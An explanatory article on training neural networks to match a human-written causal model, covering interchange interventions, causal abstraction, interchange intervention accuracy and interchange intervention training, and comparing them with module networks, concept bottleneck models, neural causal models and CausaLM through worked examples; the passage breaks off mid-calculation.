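# Training neural networks to follow a specified causal graph: early methods and their assumptions

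## Causal models and how a network can match one

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until most of the outputs are right, but nobody writes down the steps between input and answer. Most research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, therefore starts with a trained network and looks for an understandable procedure in it. A smaller family of methods starts with the procedure. The researcher writes it as a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one, and then trains the network until its internal states correspond to those variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the main early method of this kind, interchange intervention training (IIT), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They hoped that human knowledge of a task could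 make up for gaps in the training data, and that the resulting network would be easier to interpret.

Before anyone can train or test a network for "playing the part of a variable", the phrase needs an exact definition, which comes from the theory of causation.

### Variables, parents and interventions

Take the task of adding three digits, x, y and z. A person might add the first two, hold on to the sum, and then add the third. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write this procedure as a causal model:

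$$S_1 = x + y, \qquad w = z, \qquad S_2 = S_1 + w$$

Each equation computes the value of one variable from the values of other variables, called its parents. Here, x and y are the parents of S₁, and S₁ and w are the parents of the output S₂. The inputs have no parents; whoever poses the problem sets their values. In general, a causal model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each, a set of parents for each, and an equation for each variable that has parents. The equations in the models discussed here are deterministic.

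On the input (1, 2, 3), the model computes S₁ = 3 and outputs 6. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and keeps the other equations. Setting S₁ to 9 changes the output to 12 but leaves x and y at 1 and 2, because the intervention affects only what is downstream of S₁. The new output is a counterfactual, meaning what the model would have output on the same input if the intermediate sum had been 9. The operation corresponds closely to the *do* operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

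Interventions matter because different procedures can give the same outputs. A model that adds y and z first and then adds x gives the same total on all 1,000 possible inputs. But it has no variable that holds x + y, so there is nothing to set to 9.

A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are its units, the individual numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A unit's parents are the units that feed into it, and its equation is typically a weighted sum of their values followed by a fixed function. Geiger and colleagues give an example in their 2021 paper, a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. It has thirty input units that encode the digits, three hidden units, and one output unit. The first hidden unit, H₁, computes x + y, and H₂ computes z. The third, H₃, also computes x + y but has a weight of zero in the output, which is the sum of H₁ and H₂. To intervene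 on this network, an experimenter overwrites a unit's value during the computation and lets the remaining steps run.

Neural networks are unusually good subjects for causal study because every variable can be observed and manipulated. The unobserved factors that complicate causal inference in medicine or economics therefore do not arise. However, a causal model with one variable per unit, while perfectly accurate, is as hard to understand as the network itself.

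### Borrowing a value from another input

In the addition model, an experimenter can set S₁ to 9 directly. This is harder in a large network, because the value 9 may be a pattern over hundreds of units and nobody knows in advance which pattern. The interchange intervention, which Geiger, Richardson and Potts used in 2020 to study how language models handle entailment and negation, avoids this problem by copying a value from another run of the model. The experimenter runs the model on one input, the source, and records the internal value of interest. They then run it on another input, the base, replace the corresponding value with the recorded one, and read the output.

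In symbols, write M(b) for the output of a model M on the base input b, V(s) for the value that the variable or set of variables V takes when M processes the source input s, and an arrow for an intervention. Then

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V) = M_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$$

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, S₁ takes the value 9 from the source, z remains 3, and the output is 12. In the adding network, the same swap at H₁ also gives 12. A swap at H₃ leaves the output at 6 because nothing downstream depends on that unit.

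### When one causal model is a faithful summary of another

A small causal model cannot match a network unit for unit, so it has to summarise the network, and some errors in a summary show up only under interventions. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with cholesterol in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their diet experiments gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect on heart disease, and a causal model that uses only the total cannot replace one that includes LDL and HDL separately.

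Rubenstein and colleagues turned this into a requirement they called an exact transformation. One map translates states of the detailed model into states of the coarse one, and a second map does the same for interventions. For every intervention the modeller allows, intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the coarse model.

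The definition was too permissive. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other if the only intervention each allows is doing nothing and each puts all its probability on a single situation. An exact transformation therefore establishes little when the models allow few interventions. They tightened the definition in several steps, and work on neural networks uses the narrowest version, constructive abstraction. In this version, the map between states determines the map between interventions, and every intervention on the coarse model must have a counterpart in the detailed model. The detailed variables are also divided into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, with an optional leftover group that the coarse model ignores. One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and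 the coarse model keeps only each group's vote count and the winner. Fixing all the votes in a group corresponds to an intervention on the coarse model, but fixing a single voter's choice does not.

The adding network fits this pattern, with H₁ as the group for S₁, H₂ as the group for w, and H₃ left over. The alignment assigns each causal variable to a set of units, called the variable's site. The small human-written model is called the target model.

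For a target model C with one intermediate variable V, a network N, and a site Π(V), Geiger and colleagues reduce the requirement to one equation. C is a causal abstraction of N under this alignment when, for all inputs b and s,

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(C, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

The output map κ is needed because the network and the target model produce different kinds of output. A network that classifies sentences produces a score for each possible label, while the target model produces one label; κ might pick the label with the highest score. When a target model has several intermediate variables, the equation applies to one at a time and treats the others as part of the remaining rules. If b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the equation requires only that the network give the target model's ordinary answer. Causal abstraction therefore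 requires perfect behavioural accuracy (the share of ordinary inputs that the network gets right) and also requires the network to match the target model under all swaps between different inputs.

Real networks seldom satisfy the equation for every pair. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which they do:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{IntInv}(C, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)\Big]$$

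Here n is the number of possible inputs, and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The number of pairs grows as n², so experimenters usually estimate IIA from a random sample of them.

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The target model computes logical "and": V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is true when both are true. The network codes true as 1 and false as 0, and has two hidden units:

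$$H_1 = 0.45\,p + 0.05\,q, \qquad H_2 = 0.05\,p + 0.5\,q$$

The network outputs true when H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1. The sum is 1.05 on (true, true) and at most 0.55 on the other inputs, so behavioural accuracy is perfect. Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and V₁ in the base is replaced with its value from the source. The target model combines a true from the source with a true from the base and outputs true. The network adds H₁ = 0.45 and H₂ = 0.5 to get 0.95, and outputs false. It fails because the two weights of 0.05 add a small contribution from each input to the other input's hidden unit, and the sum exceeds 1 only when both contributions are present. No ordinary input produces this pair of hidden values, so testing on ordinary inputs would not reveal the dependence.

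Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 tests in all. The network fails six of them, so its IIA is 81.25 per cent. This is only slightly better than the 75 per cent a network would score by always outputting false, since the target model's answer is false in 24 of the 32 tests.

A failed test counts against only the alignment tested, since some other set of units might pass. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes another network with perfect behavioural accuracy but imperfect accuracy under swaps, and concludes only that the target model does not abstract the network under that alignment. According to Geiger and colleagues, a perfect score does show that the target model explains how the network behaves. The later general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) keeps IIA as its measure of approximate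 abstraction, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) objects that the map between network and algorithm may be too entangled to give much insight.

### Why finding a value does not show that the network uses it

An older and simpler way to look for a variable inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable's value from the network's internal states. If a probe can recover x + y from some layer, the layer contains information about x + y. This result does not show that the network works by computing x + y.

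Geiger and colleagues built a counterexample in 2021. Their network has three hidden units, which compute x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output copies the second unit and does not depend on the other two. Probes recover x + y from the first unit without error and z from the third, so the probing evidence fits the two-step addition model perfectly. But when the first unit's value on (1, 2, 3) is replaced with its value on (4, 5, 6), the output stays at 6, where the target model gives 12. Over all million ordered pairs of inputs, swapping this unit agrees with the target model only when the two values of x + y are equal, giving an IIA of 6.7 per cent.

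The same paper has evidence that such idle copies also occur in networks that were not built to contain them. The researchers took BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from MQNLI, an artificial dataset full of quantifiers and negations, on which BERT reached 88.5 per cent on the test set. A natural causal model for the task compares the two object phrases, say "stale bread" and "bread", and uses the relation between them to determine the relation between the sentences. Probes trained on 12,800 examples found the object-phrase relation at nearly every location the researchers examined, and correcting for what a probe can learn by itself did not change this pattern. Swaps between 1,000 examples that BERT had labelled correctly found the relation in a causally effective form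 at only a few locations, with the best match in the fourth layer.

The match was partial even there. The researchers looked for the largest subset of the 1,000 examples within which every swap agreed with the causal model, and their claim about how BERT works holds only on such subsets. IIT addresses this gap by using disagreements under swaps as a training signal, so that the network comes to match the target model more fully.

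### Steps of a computation and causes in the world

The word "causal" can mislead here, because a causal graph may describe either a physical system or a calculation. For Rubenstein and colleagues, an intervention stands for a physical act. If a variable records whether a light bulb is shining, setting it to zero means flipping the switch or taking out the bulb, and the model is wrong if the room does not then behave as it predicts. The addition model describes a calculation. Setting S₁ to 9 when x is 1 and y is 2 means changing the calculation partway through, since it corresponds to no possible fact about those numbers. The arrow from S₁ to S₂ means that the second step uses the result of the first.

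An algorithm produced the labels in MQNLI, so the target model is both a way to compute the answers and a true account of where they came from. Outside artificial data, a model can easily be the first without being the second. Suppose someone trained a network to predict heart disease through an internal variable for total cholesterol, and it matched its target model on every interchange intervention. The network would compute its predictions using total cholesterol, but what it implied about the effect of diet on the heart could still be wrong. Interchange interventions only compare the network with the graph, so showing that the graph is true of anything else takes separate evidence. Most methods for training a network to follow a chosen graph, including IIT, specify the steps of a computation.

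## Earlier ways to build a chosen structure into a network

Several older methods also begin with a structure that a person chose. Some fix a network's wiring so that information can travel only along certain paths. Others attach labels to internal values, or train a network to discard particular information. The methods differ in how much of the structure a person specifies and how much they leave to training.

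### Networks assembled from a parsed question

A neural module network answers questions about images and has a different layout for each kind of question. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) builds each layout from a set of small networks, called modules, and uses a standard grammatical parser to decide which modules to connect. The modules can be reused because questions share parts. For example, "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" both require finding a dog.

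To answer the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one *attend* module produces a heat map of the red regions in the image, and another produces a heat map of the circles. A *re-attend* module shifts the circle map upwards, a *combine* module intersects the shifted map with the red map, and a *measure* module turns the result into yes or no. The parse determines this layout completely. Its leaves become attend modules, its inner nodes become re-attend or combine modules depending on how many arguments they take, and its root becomes the module that gives the answer.

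The training data contain only images, questions and answers, and all the modules learn together from errors in the final answer. The attend[red] module has no built-in ability to detect red things. Andreas and colleagues call such module names "a notational convenience" and expect the right behaviour to emerge because the same module has to work for every question that mentions red.

The method correctly answered 90.6 per cent of the questions in SHAPES, a synthetic set of yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes. A network without modules scored 65.3 per cent, and always giving the more common answer scored 63.0 per cent. When trained without any questions that need six modules, the network still answered 89.7 per cent of those questions correctly. On photographs with human-written questions, the modules alone scored 42.7 per cent, and adding a recurrent network that reads the whole question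 raised the score to 54.8 per cent. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two parts, so the recurrent network can affect the answer without going through the modules.

All of this depends on the parse. In a check of 50 parses, the parser got 80 to 90 per cent of questions about simple properties right and did worse on complicated questions. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) applied the same parser to CLEVR, a set of long synthetic questions, and found that it often failed and fell back on a generic fragment, so the resulting network did not reflect the structure of the question.

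A correct layout explains the network only if the modules do what their names suggest. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, using NLVR2, a task of judging whether a sentence is true of a pair of images. They supplied correct layouts, so parser errors could not affect the result. For "All the dogs are black", the layout is to count the dogs, count the black dogs, and compare the two numbers. In 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects each module should select, and the researchers compared these boxes with the modules' outputs. They scored the match with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a module selects wrong objects or misses right ones. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the object detector that supplies the modules' candidate boxes does not propose a suitable box for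 every object.

The most accurate module network judged 71.2 per cent of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a comparable network without modules (71.7 per cent), but its F1 was 0.11. In one example, the module for finding objects gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the final count of three was still correct. The counting module had access to the boxes' visual features, so it could do the finding and filtering itself, and the modules before it received little useful training signal.

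As one remedy, Subramanian and colleagues replaced the counting module with one that has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the image. They also hid the rest of the sentence from each module, because the network's representation of "car" in "red car" already encodes that the car is red. Finally, they pretrained the finding and filtering modules on a different dataset with labelled boxes. Together these changes raised F1 substantially, to 0.47, with a small loss of accuracy, to 68.7 per cent, but the modules still fell well short of performing the operations they were named for.

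Faithful modules did not reliably generalise better. On NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to generalise best to new kinds of layout. On DROP, a reading task that involves numbers and dates, greater faithfulness helped. Supervising the modules' outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the network was trained on questions about maxima and "greater than" and tested on minima and "less than".

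### Predictions forced through labelled concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a person labels the internal values directly. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted a radiologist to be able to ask a network whether it would still predict severe arthritis if it did not think there was a bone spur in the x-ray. Their model has two parts. A function g maps the input x to a short list of concepts, and a function f maps the concepts to the prediction:

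$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Editing the concepts is meaningful because the prediction depends on the input only through them. If a network predicted the concepts as a side output, changing them would have no effect on its answer. An ordinary network becomes a bottleneck model when one layer is resized to have one unit per concept and training penalises the difference between those units and the human labels c.

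There are three ways to train the two parts. *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and separately fits f to predict y from the true labels c. *Sequential* training fits g in the same way and then fits f to g's predictions. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where L_Y and L_C measure the errors in the prediction and in each concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

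Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. For the x-rays, the network predicts a grade from 0 to 3, and the table gives the root mean square error.

| Training | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
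| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by a few percentage points. The concepts were also much easier to read from the bottleneck than by probing a standard network.

To simulate a radiologist's corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when all ten were corrected, as expected, since its f had learned from true values. But a joint model with a small λ got slightly worse after corrections. Corrections were also less effective with a linear f than with the three-layer one, even though task and concept accuracy were similar before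 correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this and concluded that the two accuracies are not enough to predict how a model will respond to an intervention.

The labels also leave much of f's behaviour undetermined. In the bird data, every member of a species has the same attributes, so the true labels contain at most 200 of the 2¹¹² possible combinations. If editing one attribute produces a combination that no species has, independent training has provided no correct answer for it. A target model in causal abstraction has a rule for every combination of values, whereas a concept bottleneck only names the values and fits f to the data.

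### Extra information in the concept scores

The concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they stand for, a problem known as leakage. A bone spur may be present or absent, but the unit that represents it can take any value between 0 and 1, or any real number, and small differences in that value can encode other information.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed this by training x-ray models with a single concept. A predictor given the true value of one concept has an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models with one concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, which they could not have achieved from the concept alone and which were close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. Independent and sequential models had errors close to those of the predictor given the true concept, and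 Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only variant that works as intended. They also used saliency maps, which estimate which parts of an image a value depends on, and found that "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird. This finding is weaker because, as they warned, existing saliency methods may be unsuitable for this purpose.

Training the concepts separately does not remove the problem, however. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network on the two concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. It reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores vary with how close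 an image lies to each concept's boundary, so they preserve a good deal of information about which digit it shows.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was true when at least two of three independent numbers were positive. The model had concept labels for only two of the numbers, and when those two had different signs, the label depended on the third. With true concept labels, the best attainable AUC was 0.875 (AUC measures how well a score separates two classes; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The joint model reached 0.999, so its two concept units must have carried information about the third number. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not help, because the unit did not consistently learn it. Removing correlations between the units did not help either.

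The simplest fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts contain no information about the label. Unrounded scores gave high accuracy, and rounding lowered it to about 50 per cent, which is chance level. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that rounding reduces predictive performance. It describes an alternative that treats the scores as probabilities, draws several lists of zeros and ones from them, and averages the resulting predictions.

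Researchers disagree about whether rounding completely eliminates leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that rounded concepts cannot leak by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about their digit images than one might expect. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the 2025 paper counts information as leakage only if it goes beyond what the true concept labels contain, and random concepts can be informative without meeting that condition. But a rounded prediction can still be wrong, and if its errors depend on the task label, it carries extra information even under this stricter definition.

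Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, rejects the aim of eliminating leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. What matters, he argues, is whether the model still responds properly to corrections, and it can learn to do so if training includes them. His added loss sets all the concepts to their true values and penalises errors in the resulting prediction:

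$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

He tested this on the bird data with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units. The model reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, against 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without leakage. It recognised the concepts about as well as that model and remained correctable. More surprisingly, the added loss made an ordinary network correctable at units that had never had concept labels.

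I read his results as strong evidence that training under interventions can achieve something that labels alone do not.

However, every intervention in this loss is a correction that sets an input's concepts to their true values and keeps its label. The loss never specifies an output for an image combined with concept values from a different image.

### One small network per variable

Neural causal models take their structure from a causal graph of a system in the world, such as a treatment and its effect on patients. Each variable in the graph gets its own small network, which takes as input the variable's parents and random noise representing unobserved influences. The connections between these networks therefore match the graph exactly, and training fits the networks to data from the system.

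*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, 2021) shows that data alone does not settle how the system responds to interventions, even though neural networks can approximate any function to arbitrary precision. The causal hierarchy theorem, which describes the limits of what anyone can learn about causes from data, applies to neural models too.

A small example shows why. Let X be whether a patient takes a drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and U a hidden state of health that can affect both. U is 1 for half the patients and 0 for the rest, and X always equals U. The network for Y receives both X and U. Compare two ways it might compute its output:

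$$\text{Model A: } Y = U \qquad\qquad \text{Model B: } Y = X$$

Both models have the correct wiring, since a network can give one of its inputs zero weight. Both also produce the same data, in which half the patients take the drug and recover and the other half do neither, so more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. But if we give everyone the drug by setting X to 1, half the patients recover in model A and all of them recover in model B.

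If no hidden factor influenced both X and Y, comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients would give the effect of the drug. Whether an effect can be learned therefore depends on the graph as well as the data. Xia's algorithm determines whether an effect can be learned and, if so, estimates it.

Even when we know a drug's average effect, we may not know how it would have changed the outcome for a particular patient. Suppose that a coin flip X decides whether a patient gets the drug, N is a second, independent coin flip, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. In one model, Y equals N. In another, Y equals N for untreated patients and 1 − N for treated ones. Half the patients recover in both models, with or without the drug, so even a perfect experiment could not distinguish the models. But if an untreated patient who did not recover had been given the drug, they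 would still be ill in the first model and would have recovered in the second. Researchers use interchange interventions to answer this sort of question about a network.

### A copy that forgets one concept

CausaLM, which Feder and colleagues published in 2021, specifies the least structure of the four. It estimates how much one concept affects a language model's predictions. The researcher names the concept and trains a copy of the model to discard information about it. The difference between the outputs of the original and the copy is the estimate.

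Suppose the model predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews and the concept is the reviewer's opinion of the food. The comparison is informative only if the copy has lost information about that opinion and nothing else. If some of that information remains, the estimated effect may be too small. If the copy also loses information about the reviewer's opinion of the service, which tends to correlate with their opinion of the food, the estimate mixes the two effects.

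Losing a value is also different from changing it. The addition model predicts the output when its intermediate sum changes, but not when the network has lost the sum. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) makes a related point, contrasting methods that remove information with its own, which can also replace it. CausaLM also compares two networks with different weights, whereas an interchange intervention compares two runs of one network. CausaLM's estimate can show that a concept matters without showing which internal steps use it.

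### What wiring and labels leave open

| Method | What a person specifies | What enforces it | What is left free | What must be assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural module networks | The modules and how a question connects them | Wiring built from the parse | What each module computes | The parse is right and modules do what their names suggest |
| Concept bottleneck models | A list of concepts, with labels | A narrow layer and a penalty for wrong concepts | How the prediction uses the concepts, and what else the scores carry | The concepts are sufficient and the scores carry little else |
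| Neural causal models | A causal graph of a system | One network per variable, wired like the graph | The function inside each network | The graph is true, and it and the data determine the effect in question |
| CausaLM | One concept to remove | Further training of a copy | All the steps from input to output | The copy forgets the whole concept and nothing else |

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a small network for logical "and" that meets these constraints but fails some interchange interventions. Its output depends only on its two hidden units, so they form a bottleneck. A threshold of 0.25 on the first unit recovers the first input without error, and the same threshold on the second unit recovers the second input. Judged as a concept bottleneck, the network has perfect concept and task accuracy. It fails those interventions because each unit also receives a little of the other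 input.

Stricter wiring would solve the problem in this case. If each hidden unit received only its own input, every swap would put the network in a state that some ordinary input also produces, so a network that was correct on all ordinary inputs would also be correct after a swap. Such wiring is not possible when a network has to compute several variables from the same pixels or words. Wiring and labels can then restrict where information flows and where an observer can read it, but they do not determine what the network outputs under an interchange intervention.

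## How interchange intervention training works

Interchange intervention training performs swaps while a network is still learning. It uses the target model's output as the label, penalises the network when its output after a swap differs from that label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* explains that the same swaps can be used either to analyse a finished network or to train one.

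Interchange intervention training (IIT) removes the need to search for an alignment between the graph's variables and sites in the network, because the researcher picks the site for each variable in advance and trains the network to use it. A large network has an astronomical number of possible sites for each variable, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out.

### One training step

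Before training, the researcher writes the target model C, chooses a site Π(V) in the network N for each intermediate variable V, and picks a loss function, which measures how far an output is from its label. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a base input b and a source input s, and pick an intermediate variable V.
2. Run the target model on s and record the value of V. Then run it on b with V set to the recorded value. The output is the label.
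3. Run the network on s and record the values of the units in Π(V).
4. Run the network on b, overwrite the units in Π(V) with the recorded values, and let the later layers compute the output.
5. Compute the loss between this output and the label.
6. Calculate how much each weight contributed to the loss, using the standard method of backpropagation, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. The target model stays fixed.

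Stanford AI Lab illustrates the procedure with the addition model, in which S₁ is the sum of the first two numbers. The base is (1, 3, 5) and the source is (4, 5, 6), so S₁ is 4 on the base and 9 on the source. Setting S₁ to 9 in the base run gives 9 + 5 = 14, which is the label. If the researcher has assigned S₁ to the hidden unit L₃, the network has to output 14 when L₃ takes its value from the source and everything else comes from the base.

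The base sums to 9 and the source to 15, but neither is the correct output after the swap. If the output does not depend on L₃, the network gives 9. If L₃ holds the sum of all three numbers and the output copies it, the network gives 15. To handle such swaps correctly in general, L₃ has to supply the sum of the first two numbers, and the third has to reach the output by another route. L₃ may also hold other information, as long as the later layers do not use it.

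Summed over all pairs of inputs, the loss for one variable is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}}(\theta) = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(C, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(N^{\theta}, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. This is the equation that defines causal abstraction, with a measure of error in place of the equals sign. It also leaves out the output map κ, which turns the network's scores into a single label. Picking the highest score gives the same label before and after most small changes in the weights, so it gives backpropagation nothing to work with. The loss uses the scores themselves.

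Geiger and colleagues use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, but the method works with other losses. When both models output probabilities, training can compare the two distributions directly. For example, *CAuSE* (2025), which trains one network to match another under swaps, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

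A target model with several intermediate variables has one such sum for each. (In a variant called typed IIT, a value can also move from one variable's site to another's.)

### Why both runs change the weights

Ordinarily, backpropagation goes from the output back through the run that produced it. After a swap, two runs have contributed to the output, so backpropagation splits at the site, with one branch continuing into the source run and the other into the base run. Stanford AI Lab calls the resulting computations "Frankenstein" graphs because they join parts from different examples.

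To see the effect on the weights, let θ now stand only for the weights below the site. Let h(s; θ) be the site's values on the source, let r(b; θ) be everything else that the base run passes upwards, and let g be the later layers. The output after the swap is g(h(s; θ), r(b; θ)), and the loss L changes with θ according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h(s;\theta)}{\partial \theta} \;+\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial r}\,\frac{\partial r(b;\theta)}{\partial \theta}$$

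The same weights process both inputs, so each weight below the site can receive two corrections. One trains the network to put the variable's value into the site, and the other trains it to carry the rest of the information around the site. The later layers receive only one correction because they run only once, on the mixture.

A network with one shared weight u shows the two terms separately. Let H₁ = ux and H₂ = uy, and let the output be H₁ + H₂. Take (x, y) = (1, 2) as the base input and (4, 5) as the source input, and replace H₁ in the base run with its value from the source run. The output is then 4u + 2u, so its derivative with respect to u is 6, of which 4 comes from the source run and 2 from the base run. Without the replacement, the derivative would be 1 + 2 = 3.

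The source run contributes to the derivative only if the program keeps a record of how it computed the borrowed value. If it stores that value as a plain number, the derivative above falls to 2, and the source run no longer trains the weights that produced the value. Geiger and colleagues note that the borrowed value in IIT is a computation graph, not a simple constant. The software library *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) handles this. It attaches one piece of code to the network to save values during the source run and another to overwrite them during the base run. The same swap can be used for analysis or training, depending on whether the user turns on gradients for the network's weights.

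If the site covers a whole layer and nothing bypasses it, the swap removes all information from the base. The network then produces its ordinary output on the source, and the base run contributes no correction. The site must therefore be small enough that the rest of the base's information can reach the output by another route.

### Ordinary training and the choice of pairs

The full sum already includes ordinary training, in the terms where b and s are the same input. But these terms are a tiny share of the total. In the three-digit addition task, a pair drawn at random repeats the same input once in a thousand draws. In practice, researchers therefore add the usual task loss:

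$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}}$$

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes the combined loss in this form, where λ sets the weight of the swaps relative to ordinary examples. Geiger and colleagues gave both losses a weight of 1 when they trained BERT on MQNLI, the artificial sentence-entailment dataset. If the target model gives the right answers, the two losses do not conflict in principle, because a network that matches it under every swap also gives the right answers when nothing is swapped.

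Large experiments cannot use every pair of base and source examples. The MQNLI training set had 500,000 examples, which make 250 billion ordered pairs. Geiger and colleagues used one million of these, or four in every million, by drawing 50,000 base examples and 20 sources for each. They reused the same pairs in every pass through the data.

For each base, the researchers also tried to include ten sources for which the swap changed the target model's answer, rather than drawing every source at random. Swaps that leave the answer unchanged are weaker training examples, because a network whose output doesn't depend on the site can get them right. This also complicates IIA as a measure, since such a network can score well on these pairs. In a separate navigation task, the researchers found that the way they formed pairs affected performance, and they left the question for future work. The formula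 counts every pair equally, so it doesn't help in choosing them.

### The "and" network before and after an update

The small network for logical "and" makes the procedure concrete enough to check by hand. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, it computes

$$H_1 = 0.45\,p + 0.05\,q, \qquad H_2 = 0.05\,p + 0.5\,q, \qquad z = H_1 + H_2 - 1$$

and outputs true when the score z is above zero. The output weights are both 1 and the bias is −1. H₁ is the site for V₁, and H₂ is the site for V₂.

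The table lists the six interchange interventions, out of 32, that the network fails. In all six, the target model outputs true and the network outputs false. The last column gives the score after the training update described below.

| Variable swapped | Base | Source | H₁ | H₂ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | (false, true) | (true, true) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.181 |
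| V₁ | (true, true) | (true, false) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.181 |
| V₁ | (false, true) | (true, false) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.129 |
| V₂ | (true, true) | (false, true) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.181 |
| V₂ | (true, false) | (true, true) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.181 |
| V₂ | (true, false) | (false, true) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.129 |

(The columns for H₁ and H₂ show their values before the update.)

Four of the failures occur only because a score of exactly zero counts as false. If zero counted as true, only two tests would fail, and IIA would be 93.75 per cent instead of 81.25. The table also contains only three different pairs of hidden values. Taking H₁ from one input and H₂ from another gives the same result whichever input is the base, so each failure appears once under V₁ and once under V₂.

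Geiger and colleagues print the network's weights before and after one training update. The step size and swap given here are inferred from those numbers. A single step of size 0.1 with the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two labels) reproduces the new weights if the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false) and the swapped variable is V₁. Reversing the two inputs and swapping V₂ instead would give the same update.

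After the swap, H₁ is 0.45 and H₂ is 0.5, so z is −0.05. The logistic function converts this score into a probability of true:

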